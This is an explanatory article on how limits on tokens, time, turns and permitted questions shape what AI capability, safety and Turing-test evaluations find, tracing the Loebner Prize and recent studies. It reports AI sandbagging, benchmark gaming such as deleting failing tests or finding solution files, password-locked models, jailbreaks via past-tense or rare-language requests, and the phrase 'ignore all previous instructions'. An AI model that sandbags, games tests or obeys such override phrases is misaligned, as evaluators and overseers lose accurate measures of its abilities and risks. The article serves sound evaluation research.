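# How Limits on Questions, Time and Interaction Affect What AI Evaluations Detect

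## The limits placed on evaluators and the two errors they cause

Companies and governments test AI models to find out what the models can do and what harm they might cause, and the limits of a test affect its result. In 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, estimated the length of the hacking tasks that leading models complete four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled human would need. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 when the researchers changed only the cap on tokens, from 2.5 million to 50 million per task. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.

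Every evaluator works within an evaluation budget, which consists of the time, turns, attempts, tokens, tools, model access and staff effort allowed for a test. If the budget is too small, the evaluator may miss something that is there. People who see only the final score may not know this happened.

### What evaluators look for

An evaluation is a systematic test of an AI system's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or effects, before or after its release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much this way and notes that companies and governments rely partly on evaluations when deciding whether to release a model.

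A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, whether or not it normally would. Evaluators might give it graduate-level science questions or ask it to break into a simulated company network. A safety evaluation tests whether a model or its safeguards produce or allow harm. Safeguards are protective measures, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Much safety evaluation is red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. The main advantage of a red team over a fixed list of questions is that it can change its approach in response to what the system does.

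Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model's reply to a bare question is often a poor guide to what a determined person could get it to do. Evaluators therefore write prompts that encourage planning, let the model use a command line, or have it produce several answers and pick the best. They may also build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers all of these techniques. Some evaluators also train the model further. Under-elicitation means testing a model with too little of this work.

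A test has a null result when it ends without finding the harm or capability it was designed to detect. For example, a red team might get no dangerous answer, or a model might fail to break into a network. Most of the difficulty with limited budgets is in interpreting null results.

### The limits

Most tests impose several limits at once. The common ones are these:

- Permitted questions: evaluators may leave some dangerous skills untested, because testing them would mean prompting a model to carry out steps in weapons development.
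- Minutes: published tests on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands to a computer, typically stop after 3.3 hours at the latest, by the reckoning of McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*.
- Turns: a turn is one exchange between evaluator and model, or one step that a model takes in its environment, and tests on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro typically allow up to 250.
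- Attempts: many tests accept a single answer to each problem, whereas McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999.
- Tokens: AISI's lower cap in the hacking tests was 2.5 million per task.
- Tools: evaluators may cut off a model's internet access so that it cannot look up the answers.
- Access to the model's internals: a tester may see nothing but final answers, though METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, also received the raw chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the text in which the model reasons before it answers.
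- Staff effort: METR designed its guidelines for elicitation so that a small, experienced team could hopefully follow them within a month, and still calls the work labor-intensive.

The limits interact, so it is hard to judge any one of them alone. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a cap on turns or a timeout can make scores level off as the token cap rises, because the model is stopped before it can use the extra tokens. An evaluator who raises the token cap tenfold and sees the score level off could easily mistake this for the limit of the model's ability.

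Limits on the model and limits on the evaluator also lead to different mistakes. A token cap constrains the model as it works on a problem, while a ban on certain questions constrains the person trying to catch the model out.

### Two errors

When a limit cuts short a model's work, evaluators can miss a capability it has. A model working on a long task tries something, sees it fail, looks for the cause and tries again. If the tokens run out halfway through, the scorer records the same failure as for a model that had no idea where to begin. McFadyen and colleagues compare this to evaluating a human expert under severe time pressure. AISI found that, at least in hacking and software engineering, tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for judging danger.

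A model can fail a task it is able to do, for example because it ran out of budget. In its guidelines for elicitation, METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which a tester could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious fix, with a middle category for fixes that help on some tasks and hurt on others. Spurious failures include those caused by an incorrectly set token or time limit that ends the run early, a software bug that cuts off the end of the instructions, or a refusal on ethical grounds that a little further training would remove. An evaluator who counts such failures as inability understates the danger, and a developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

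Limits on the questioner can instead cause evaluators to miss a weakness. In the Turing test, for example, an interrogator questions a human and a machine and decides which is the human. If the organizers rule out the questions that a program would answer badly, or end the conversation before the interrogator reaches them, the program may pass for human.

Safeguards can look strong for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which people got past a model's safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and other cases in which safeguards failed in a language uncommon in the training data. A red team that wrote only in present-tense English would have missed both weaknesses, even though its report would have been accurate about everything it tried. Bengio and colleagues also describe models that developers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These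 models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

The two errors misstate the machine's ability in opposite directions. When the limits are too tight, a hacking model looks less able than it is, and a chatbot looks more human than it is. But both a hidden capability and a hidden weakness make the system look safer than it is.

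A limit does not always affect what an evaluation detects. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit from a typical 16,000 to 10 million, and scores barely changed. They also cite studies in which longer runs made models perform worse. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code it has written, and little when it gets no useful feedback. Evaluators usually cannot tell in advance whether a limit will affect the results, and the direct way to find out is to relax it and compare scores.

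### Finding something and failing to find it

If a red team gets a model to write working instructions for making a poison, and can get them again on another day, the model can produce such instructions, even if it refuses on other occasions. But if the team tries for a week and gets nothing, that result doesn't by itself show whether the model is unable to produce the instructions or the team didn't find the right request.

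Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model is capable of it. A null result is weak evidence about a rare harm, because a capable model is almost as likely to produce one as an incapable model. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the experience of red teams. They note that the risks are not necessarily low when testers find none, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. A red team's findings also depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of rounds of attack and the tools available to the model.

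The same asymmetry applies to capability evaluations. If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound on what the model can do, because the test doesn't show how much more it can do.

A model's success on a task shows that it has the skill being tested only if it used that skill, so evaluators have to check how it succeeded. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union), warns that models sometimes score highly without solving the task. They search for the benchmark's answers online, remove the tests that their code fails, or find a solution file left in the testing environment. A model may also have memorized a solution during training.

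How informative a null result is depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if one existed. If a harm is common enough that a test of a given size should detect it, a null result is strong evidence against it, and Kaur shows that this can outweigh the evidence from a single harmful answer. A null result is very weak evidence against a harm so rare that the test would probably have missed it. The method of attack matters too. A failed attack is informative if that attack nearly always works on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones, but not if it works equally often on both, however high its usual success rate.

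So it makes sense to test the evaluation procedure as well as the model. METR recommends that evaluators first apply their procedure to a reference model whose ability they roughly know. It also suggests trying a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to conceal a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure cannot bring out a skill that the researchers know is there, its failure to find a skill in a new model is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

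Even a generous budget may not prevent null results caused by sandbagging, which is a model's deliberate underperformance on a test. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts a single policy for the whole test, asking it ten thousand questions may reveal little more than asking it a few, because every answer reflects the same policy.

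### Why evaluators accept limits

Given all this, one might expect evaluators to remove every limit they can. They have good reasons to keep some.

The most obvious reason for limits is cost. Tests use computing power and people's time, and AISI notes that an evaluator who sets the token budget too high risks paying for tokens that add nothing to the estimate. Limits also make results comparable. AISI kept its 2.5-million-token cap for this reason when it tracked progress over time in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do. When systems compete, equal limits keep the contest fair, since the results mean little if one entrant gets ten minutes of gentle questions and another gets an hour of hard ones. Staff safety rules out some tests, because nobody should have to carry out a dangerous procedure to learn whether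 a model described it correctly. Real attackers also have limited budgets, so a test with modest resources can realistically show what a poorly funded criminal could achieve.

The arguments from comparability and from attackers' budgets are weaker than they first appear. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so even under a shared cap, the size of the gap between two models depends on where the evaluator sets the limit. Testing with a poorly funded criminal's budget reveals little about what a well-funded state could do, which is partly why McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing across a range of budgets. The chosen budget also goes out of date, because the same criminal can afford a longer run as token prices fall. METR warns that if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it, other people can train it further and bring out abilities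 that the original evaluators never saw.

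## The 1991 Loebner Prize: restricted topics and a ban on trick questions

The Loebner Prize was an annual contest for conversational computer programs. Its first round, held in Boston on 8 November 1991, was the first public attempt at a Turing test. The organizers limited what the interrogators could ask, and half of them mistook the winning program for a human.

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In his "imitation game", an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman, who both claim to be the woman, and tries to work out who is telling the truth. A computer then takes the man's place. The version now in use leaves out gender, and the interrogator only has to tell the human from the machine. Turing predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than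 a 70 percent chance of correctly telling the two apart after five minutes.

Turing reasoned that people show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine that converses just as well must be intelligent too. Passing the test would show intelligence, though an intelligent machine might still fail. The argument depends on the interrogator's freedom to raise any subject, and he chose typed questions and answers because they could cover "almost any of the fields of human endeavor".

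### The contest in Boston

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, promised $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test. The psychologist Robert Epstein organized the contest. The committee that planned it for almost two years included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. Quine and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose program ELIZA had imitated a psychotherapist in the 1960s. The fullest account is *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at the event. He reports that the committee saw early on that no program of the time could pass the test as Turing described it. The committee therefore added two rules. The judges (the contest's name for interrogators) had to keep to the topic posted at each terminal. They also had to avoid "trickery or guile" and respond as they would to another person.

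The committee found its ten judges through a newspaper advertisement, looking for people with no expertise in computer science. In the interview, applicants chatted with ELIZA on a laptop that was not wired to any other machine. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that more than half of them said they had been talking to a human.

Each judge was to rank all the terminals from least to most human, then draw a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people. The average rank decided who won a $1,500 prize. The line did not affect the prize, but it recorded which programs each judge had mistaken for people.

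The committee had planned for six programs and four "confederates", humans whom the judges would compare with the programs. Rented computers failed on the day, and after almost two hours of repairs the contest began with only two confederates. The organizers also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines.

On average, the judges ranked both humans above every program. Five of the ten judges thought the best program, Joseph Weintraub's, was human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation". Two judges thought a program about dissatisfaction in relationships was human, and one thought so of a program that played a seven-year-old. No judge mistook the programs on Burgundy wines, dry martinis or small talk for a human. In all, eight of the sixty judgments of programs were wrong.

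Some judges also mistook a human for a machine. Cynthia Clay's topic was Shakespeare, and one judge thought no human could know as much about the plays as she did. Shieber and Discover (1992) say that three judges called her a computer, but Seibel, who bought the transcripts and interviewed Clay, says two. Epstein gave the number as two in a 1992 message that Shieber quotes, and as three in a later account.

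The two missing confederates may explain one or two of the errors. The committee had told the judges that at least two terminals were human, and exactly two were. A judge who took Clay for a machine therefore had to classify at least one program as human to reach two. Epstein accepted that this could have happened in two cases. He added that three of the five judges who mistook Weintraub's program for a human had ranked it above one or both of the real people, which the shortage of humans doesn't explain.

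### Why the judges missed it

Weintraub's program used much the same methods as ELIZA. It searched the judge's message for a trigger word and printed a stored quip, or swapped the pronouns in the judge's sentence and returned it with a stock opening. The results were often absurd. When one judge asked why it couldn't give a direct answer to a direct question, the program replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?"

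At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber pointed out that this counted as trickery. The referees had discussed that technique with the committee the night before. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

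He had only a moment to think, and there were permitted ways to identify the program, since the other five judges did so. But the choice of topic had made their job harder. Shieber calls Weintraub's strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program by the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby that imitated a paranoid patient. In an experiment published in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and did no better than chance at telling them apart. Paranoid patients often ignore a question or answer beside the point, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing a simulation of a patient who never responds, which would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

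"Whimsical conversation" gave Weintraub's program the same protection. As Shieber notes, it is a style of talking and hardly a topic. Nonsense from a terminal devoted to Burgundy is good evidence of a machine, because a human wine lover would rarely produce it, but it is weak evidence in whimsical conversation, where a human might well talk nonsense too. Any reply that made sense counted in the program's favor. Epstein told Discover that people accept wise men, poets and the mentally ill as human even when they talk nonsense.

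The pattern of errors fits this explanation. All eight involved programs with some excuse for odd answers: the whimsical talker, the child, and the relationship program, which was Colby's entry and a variation on PARRY. Still, six programs are a small sample, and Weintraub's may also have been the best written. It won again in 1992 under the topic "men vs. women" and in 1993 under "liberal or conservative", where nonsense is harder to excuse.

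Entrants could also cite the contest's rules to avoid answering questions. Education Week's *Focus on Technology* (1994) printed transcripts from the 1993 contest, in which one program's topic was bad marriage. When a judge asked how many times it had been married, the program replied, "According to the rules, I can't tell you anything personal about myself". At the same contest, five of the eight judges mistook a human for a program. This person, whose topic was abortion, kept switching sides because they enjoyed a good argument.

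The rules on questions were not the only reason the judges did badly in 1991. Computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, and Seibel could usually do so within a page or two of transcript. They saw only answers to permitted questions, so those answers contained enough evidence for an informed reader. The committee's preference for inexperienced judges must have contributed to the poor results, and the seven-minute limit may have too. One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she had assumed each terminal was "human until proven computer". That assumption favors the programs when judges may not ask the questions that would give the most direct proof.

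### What counts as a natural question

The committee and the referees spent some time trying to define natural conversation without trickery. Someone suggested allowing anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an airplane. Shieber applies this test to the topic of Washington, DC. A first-time visitor could fairly ask "Are there any zoos in Washington?", but asking whether the city is bigger than a breadbasket is clearly a trick. "Are there any dogs in Washington?" sounds odd, though asking whether there are *many* dogs sounds better. Asking about marmosets is odd again, unless the question is about marmosets in the Washington zoo.

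No referee could enforce such distinctions consistently, and they also rule out some of the most useful questions. Everyone knows that Washington has dogs, so a traveler doesn't ask whether it does, and a programmer is unlikely to have stored an answer.

The topic rule was no easier to apply. One referee thought the marmoset question was out of bounds because it wasn't strictly about the city. During the contest a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" while the referees behind her were still worrying about whether the question was about Shakespeare. In his chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), which he edited with Roberts and Beber, Epstein recalls similar debates on the evening before the contest, such as whether a judge could ask what the basketball player Michael Jordan wore if the topic was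 clothing.

Shieber and his fellow referees had almost nothing to do on the day of the contest because everyone behaved well. This is little evidence of how much the ban mattered, since its main effect would have been on questions that the judges thought of but never typed, which don't appear in the transcripts.

Shieber traces the trouble to a confusion between a domain and a task. A domain is a subject area, such as finance. A task is a particular job, such as withdrawing money from a bank account, which a machine can do fully without being able to do anything else. Restricting the domain need not make the task any easier. Shieber notes that Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, would have had no more success if he had asked his machine to multiply only even numbers. A real conversation about Washington can turn to crime, food, architecture or animals,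 so a program that could hold one would need most of the abilities that Turing's full test demands. The topic rule therefore left the task nearly as hard as before, while the ban on trickery made it easier for a program to seem human without performing it.

Language-processing researchers were already testing their systems on restricted tasks, such as answering plain-English database queries, which they could score without relying on lay judges' impressions. Shieber admitted that these tests also had problems. Entrants in the Message Understanding Conferences, competitions sponsored by the US defense research agency DARPA, had increasingly turned to spotting keywords and matching templates. He concluded that any behavioral test easy enough for the programs of the day would reward tricks, and proposed replacing the Loebner contest with an occasional prize for important discoveries.

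### The case for restricting the questions

The committee knew that it was protecting the programs. Epstein writes that an open-ended test would have been "a disaster", because computers knew so little that any judge could have exposed them quickly. Allen Newell, a pioneer of AI who advised the committee, was especially insistent on protecting them. The committee also insisted on everyday topics, since a program that specialized in moon rocks would have been too easy to recognize. It saw the restrictions as temporary and talked of holding an unrestricted contest every fifth year or so. A program could win the $100,000 only in an unrestricted contest.

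These reasons have some force, since a contest has to produce a winner and judges cannot say which program is best if every program fails at the first question. But the entrants picked their own topics, so the ranking compared topics as well as programs. The public also had trouble distinguishing the restricted test from the real one. A newspaper headline the next day read "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett, on the committee's behalf, threatened to sue. In 1985, Dennett had warned that tacit restrictions on judges' questions often lead people to overestimate computers drastically.

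Shieber also objected that the prize came too early. He imagined a prize for human-powered flight in 1492, awarded every year to whoever got highest off the ground. A man with springs on his shoes wins, and since a year is too short to invent the wing, everyone else builds bigger springs. Loebner answered in *Why a Loebner Prize* that a guaranteed annual award gives people time to pursue long-term goals and some reward along the way. He added that work on springs might also have been useful, for example in making mail coaches more comfortable. His main purpose was to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades but never formally tried.

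Loebner was right that holding the test would teach people something about it. The arguments over dogs and marmosets arose because a committee had to write rules that real judges could follow. The early contests support Shieber's view on progress in AI. The number of programs fell from six to three in the second year, and Weintraub won four of the first five contests. Loebner's case for an annual prize also doesn't require a ban on trick questions.

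The philosopher Robert French made a better argument for some restriction in 1990. He held that unrestricted questions make the test too hard, because they can expose any mind that hasn't lived a human life. Words carry associations that people build up over years of experience with a human body. Seibel summarizes one of French's examples, a being exactly like a human except that its eyes are on its kneecaps. Long trousers and crawling would mean something quite different to this being. A clever interrogator could detect the difference, although the position of its eyes has nothing to do with its intelligence.

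If the aim is to detect intelligence, French's argument is a good reason to exclude questions that depend on having a human body or upbringing, but it doesn't support the 1991 rules. An intelligent creature with eyes on its knees would notice if someone typed gibberish or asked the same question four times, so Weintraub's two methods would have been fair to it. It might have had more trouble with permitted topics such as martinis and unhappy relationships. The Loebner judges were looking for the most *human* contestant, and even French's questions are fair for that purpose.

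### Opening the topics

Dennett tried to reform the contest. With the computer scientist Danny Bobrow, he proposed a qualifying round modeled on the compulsory figures in ice skating. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or handle arguments with an unstated premise, before they could compete in the conversational final. This would have added the kind of restricted task that Shieber found missing. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned. The rest of the committee resigned too, as Loebner recalled in *Re: Turing Test question* (2001), an email to another researcher. Dennett later told Salon that no serious laboratory would enter a contest whose rules "didn't permit putting a real strain on the competitors", but the reporter suspected him of wanting to keep out the hobbyists (*Artificial stupidity, Part 2*, 2003).

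In 1995 the organizers dropped both restrictions. Judges could now raise any subject, ask trick questions and type nonsense. In *How MegaHAL Works*, Jason Hutchens, the programmer who won the following year, says he considers this the first formal Turing test that met Turing's specification. The programs did considerably worse than before, according to *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1997). Free questioning was probably one cause, but the organizers had changed the judges at the same time. All of them now worked in or around the computer industry, and most were computer journalists, so the contest doesn't show how much of the drop came from free questioning rather than the change of judges.

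Weintraub won again anyway. The prize still went to the highest-ranked program, however badly it did, so an entrant needed only to be less obviously a program than the others. Thomas Whalen had won in 1994 with a program that answered questions on a single topic. For the open contest he invented a character with little to talk about, a night cleaner who read no newspapers, missed prime-time television and was in trouble over a stolen radio. But the judges preferred to bring up their own subjects. Whalen found that they had little patience with "I don't know" and were less bothered by irrelevant replies. Weintraub's program contained many such replies, which Whalen had refused to use.

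Hutchens built his winning program in a month to show that the contest was flawed. He studied transcripts from earlier years and wrote witty answers in advance to the tricks judges liked to play, such as setting sums or typing made-up words. He also kept the program from ever repeating itself word for word, which he had found to be the biggest giveaway. A trick question that exposes every program one year is much less useful once entrants have read the transcript.

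Longer conversations exposed the programs of 2006. Each judge had 25 minutes, and MIT Technology Review's *How to Be Human* (2006) reports that the programs could not keep a conversation flowing for long. Kevin Warwick, a cyberneticist who had also judged in 2001, was disappointed by how little they had improved. In 2008 the judges had five minutes to talk to a human and a program side by side. Discover's *Computers Take the Turing Test for Artificial Intelligence, But Fall Short* reports that no program fooled 30 percent of them, though each fooled at least one. The best fooled three of the twelve judges. Weintraub's much cruder program had fooled five of ten in 1991, when its author chose the topic and judges could not ask trick questions. In 2010 judges could again type anything they liked, and the winning program fooled one of them, according to its makers, Wilcox and Wilcox (2011).

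The contest ended in 2019 without anyone having won the $100,000 prize. That year, the organizers dropped the imitation game. Members of the public, including schoolchildren, chatted with seventeen programs over four days and voted for their favorites. They could ask anything, but there were no human contestants, and the visitors knew in advance that they were talking to machines.

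## Five, fifteen and unlimited minutes in the Turing test

Loebner Prize judges had between five and 25 minutes for each conversation, depending on the year. Five minutes is now the usual length of a Turing test. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have passed at both five and fifteen minutes. But when researchers in New Zealand removed the time limit, 36 of 37 interrogators identified the machine. This is only weak evidence that the short limits kept interrogators from telling the machine from a human, because the New Zealand experiment also used a different model with different instructions.

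### Where the five minutes came from

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set no time limit for his game. The five minutes come from his forecast that by 2000 interrogators would be right at most 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questioning. His standard for success was whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a computer in the game as when a man was pretending to be a woman. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, note that in a 1952 radio discussion Turing expected a machine to need at least 100 years to pass. His 1950 forecast looked only 50 years ahead, so unless he had doubled his estimate in two years, he can't have thought of a 30 percent error rate after five minutes as a pass.

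The organizers of a 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London treated the forecast as a pass mark anyway. Thirty interrogators held five-minute typed conversations, and a program would pass if they mistook it for a human more than 30 percent of the time, according to Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014). Eugene Goostman, a program that played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced ten of the thirty that it was human, as Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports. The organizers announced this as the first pass in history in the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014).

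If the program had convinced one fewer interrogator, it would have scored exactly 30 percent and missed the threshold. At a 2012 event it had convinced 29.17 percent, according to the contest's blog post, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. Random guessing would have been wrong half the time, so interrogators who were wrong a third of the time could still tell the program from a person better than chance. Critics also objected to the character. A boy writing in a foreign language has an excuse for odd answers, as did PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient.

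### Five minutes

A pass mark of 50 percent is harder to reach. The interrogator talks to a human and a machine at the same time, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance at picking the human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that two language models reached this mark in five-minute games. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds fifteen-minute games.

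The two cognitive scientists recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side and could send one message at a time, up to 300 characters long. The software delayed the machine's replies according to their length, so that they didn't arrive implausibly fast. Across 1,023 games, the median conversation had eight messages and the median game lasted 4.2 minutes. A typical interrogator therefore sent each contestant about four messages before choosing.

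The interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 percent of its games when it was told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same persona, won 56 percent of its games. With a plain instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus some background facts, GPT-4.5 won 36 percent and LLaMa 38 percent. An older model, GPT-4o, won 21 percent with the plain instruction, about the same as the 1960s program ELIZA, at 23 percent.

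The persona prompt is a form of elicitation, and it had a larger effect than any change in time limit these researchers tried. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but are less able to work out how to do so. Anyone who tested them on undergraduates with only the plain instruction would have concluded that they fail.

When a machine wins about half its games, its pass is a null result: the interrogators looked for a difference and didn't find one. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that the interrogators could find one. The interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77 percent of the time, so they weren't just guessing. But ELIZA is easy to spot, so this is poor evidence that the same people would notice a subtle flaw in a modern model. GPT-4.5's result wasn't null, because the interrogators responded to some difference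 between it and the humans and took it as a sign that the machine was the person.

Most interrogators asked questions that a language model can answer well. They made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50 percent, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Interrogators were most accurate when they made odd remarks, hit random keys, or typed phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a language model drop its role. Few people did any of this, although no rule prevented it, unlike in 1991, when trick questions were banned. Jones and Bergen caution that these tactics may not have caused the better results, because skilled interrogators may have been the ones to think of them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models have learned from a great deal of text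 about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

Choosing the questions seems to have given interrogators little advantage in a related experiment. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 undergraduates read transcripts of conversations of up to five minutes, in which other students had questioned either a person or a machine. The readers were right 60 percent of the time and the questioners 64 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If interrogators gain so little from asking their own questions, they probably would not gain much from extra minutes of similar questioning.

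### Fifteen minutes

Jones and Bergen repeated their test with a fifteen-minute limit on 205 new participants from Prolific, who played 396 games. This time nobody could finish early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to its successor, GPT-5. Both modern models passed again. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human in 59.3 percent of its games and LLaMa in 55.6 percent, while ELIZA fell to 16.8 percent.

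GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.5, which had won 75.5 percent of its five-minute games against Prolific participants. The extra time may have exposed it, or GPT-5 may have been worse at imitating a person. Only LLaMa and ELIZA played both five- and fifteen-minute games. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa's win rate fell from 64.7 to 55.6 percent and ELIZA's from 27.4 to 16.8. With this many games, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten for each system. Since both rates fell, the ten extra minutes may have helped the interrogators somewhat, but they still picked LLaMa as the human more often than they picked the real person.

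### No limit

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's original description as closely as they could. They put the contestants in one room and the interrogator in another, with a laptop for each conversation. Each person played only once, after a practice session. The interrogator gave a verdict by labelling one laptop "COMPUTER" and the other "HUMAN". The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students from the computer version of the game because Turing had said in 1952 that the questioners should not be experts on machines.

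They also ran the game in which a man pretends to be a woman, which earlier experimenters had generally left out. Turing's pass mark is the rate at which interrogators choose wrongly in this game, where both contestants are human. Of 37 interrogators, 16 (43 percent) were right, which is consistent with guessing. In the computer game, played by OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, 36 of 37 were right. To pass, the model would have had to fool about as many interrogators as the men did.

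The computer games lasted about 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, while the man-woman games averaged 24 minutes. Only four of the computer games ended within five minutes, all with a correct identification. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter time limits may explain the passes other researchers have reported.

### Do short limits explain the passes?

A five-minute limit may make it harder for interrogators to identify the machine. In a three-way test the interrogator has to divide the five minutes between two contestants, and people in a hurry may fall back on simpler questions. Long replies from a chatbot can also use up the time, although the 300-character cap in the San Diego games limited this. Even a fifteen-minute limit would have cut off roughly four in ten of the New Zealand computer games. But people who take 14 minutes without a limit might have reached the same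 verdict in five.

The results do little to separate the effect of time from the effects of other factors. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator correctly picked the human. The figures for five and fifteen minutes come from Jones and Bergen's Prolific participants, and the figure for unlimited time comes from Temtsin and colleagues.

| Machine and its instructions | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | No limit |
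|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, slangy persona | 24% | – | – |
| GPT-5, slangy persona | – | 41% | – |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, slangy persona | 35% | 44% | – |
| GPT-4.5, plain instruction | 58% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, plain instruction | 75% | – | – |
| ELIZA | 73% | 83% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, formal student | – | – | 97% |

No machine played both with and without a time limit. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and its instructions may have hurt its performance more than the time allowed did. They told it to be a student at the University of Canterbury, to make frequent grammatical errors and to answer "in formal language". Rathi and colleagues found that people gave excessive formality as one reason for judging a contestant to be a machine. The prompt also named the university without giving the model any facts about it. Jones and Bergen gave their models local information, such as the current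 course schedule, but still suspected that their undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants partly because the undergraduates could ask about slang or lunch spots on campus.

Interrogators have also caught machines in short games. Across both groups of participants, they correctly picked the human over GPT-4o in 79 percent of five-minute games. Temtsin and colleagues describe another researcher's experiment in which interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten seven-minute games. That experiment was tiny and its method is incompletely described, but its result is close to that of the New Zealand experiment, where games lasted twice as long on average.

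Temtsin and colleagues also checked whether longer games within their experiment produced better verdicts. They fitted a statistical model that predicted a correct verdict from the type of game and its duration. The type of game mattered a great deal, but duration had no significant effect (p = 0.170). This is weak evidence against their own suggestion, because only one interrogator got the computer game wrong, so nearly all the information about duration comes from the man-woman game. The interrogators also chose when to stop. Those who spot the machine at once finish early while those who are unsure keep typing, which can hide a real benefit from extra time.

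The same problem affects the five-minute games in San Diego, which interrogators could end early. Jones and Bergen found no significant effect of duration overall (p = 0.17), but longer games were associated with more accurate verdicts against LLaMa and less accurate ones against ELIZA. The ELIZA result may be because most interrogators recognized it quickly and only the confused ones kept playing. In the fifteen-minute games, where everyone had to use the full time, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy.

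So the model and prompt clearly matter a lot, and time may matter a little. To measure the effect of time, an experiment would have to use the same models and prompts throughout and assign the length of each game at random. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or more, with expert interrogators, rewards for correct answers, or a chance to practice with feedback. Longer games might help interrogators who have learned what to ask, even if they do little for beginners.

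### Conversations of 110 turns and recordings of 20 seconds

Two other experiments seem to give contradictory results about the effect of conversation length. Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024), in *X-Turing*, found that longer conversations made the models of that time much easier to detect. They gave each model 100 turns of a real person's chat history and told it to imitate that person. Volunteers then read pairs of conversations and tried to identify the one involving the machine. GPT-4 fooled them 51.9 percent of the time after 3 turns, 38.9 percent after 10 and 13.3 percent after 110. Alibaba's Qwen-110B dropped from 44.6 percent to 1.1 percent.

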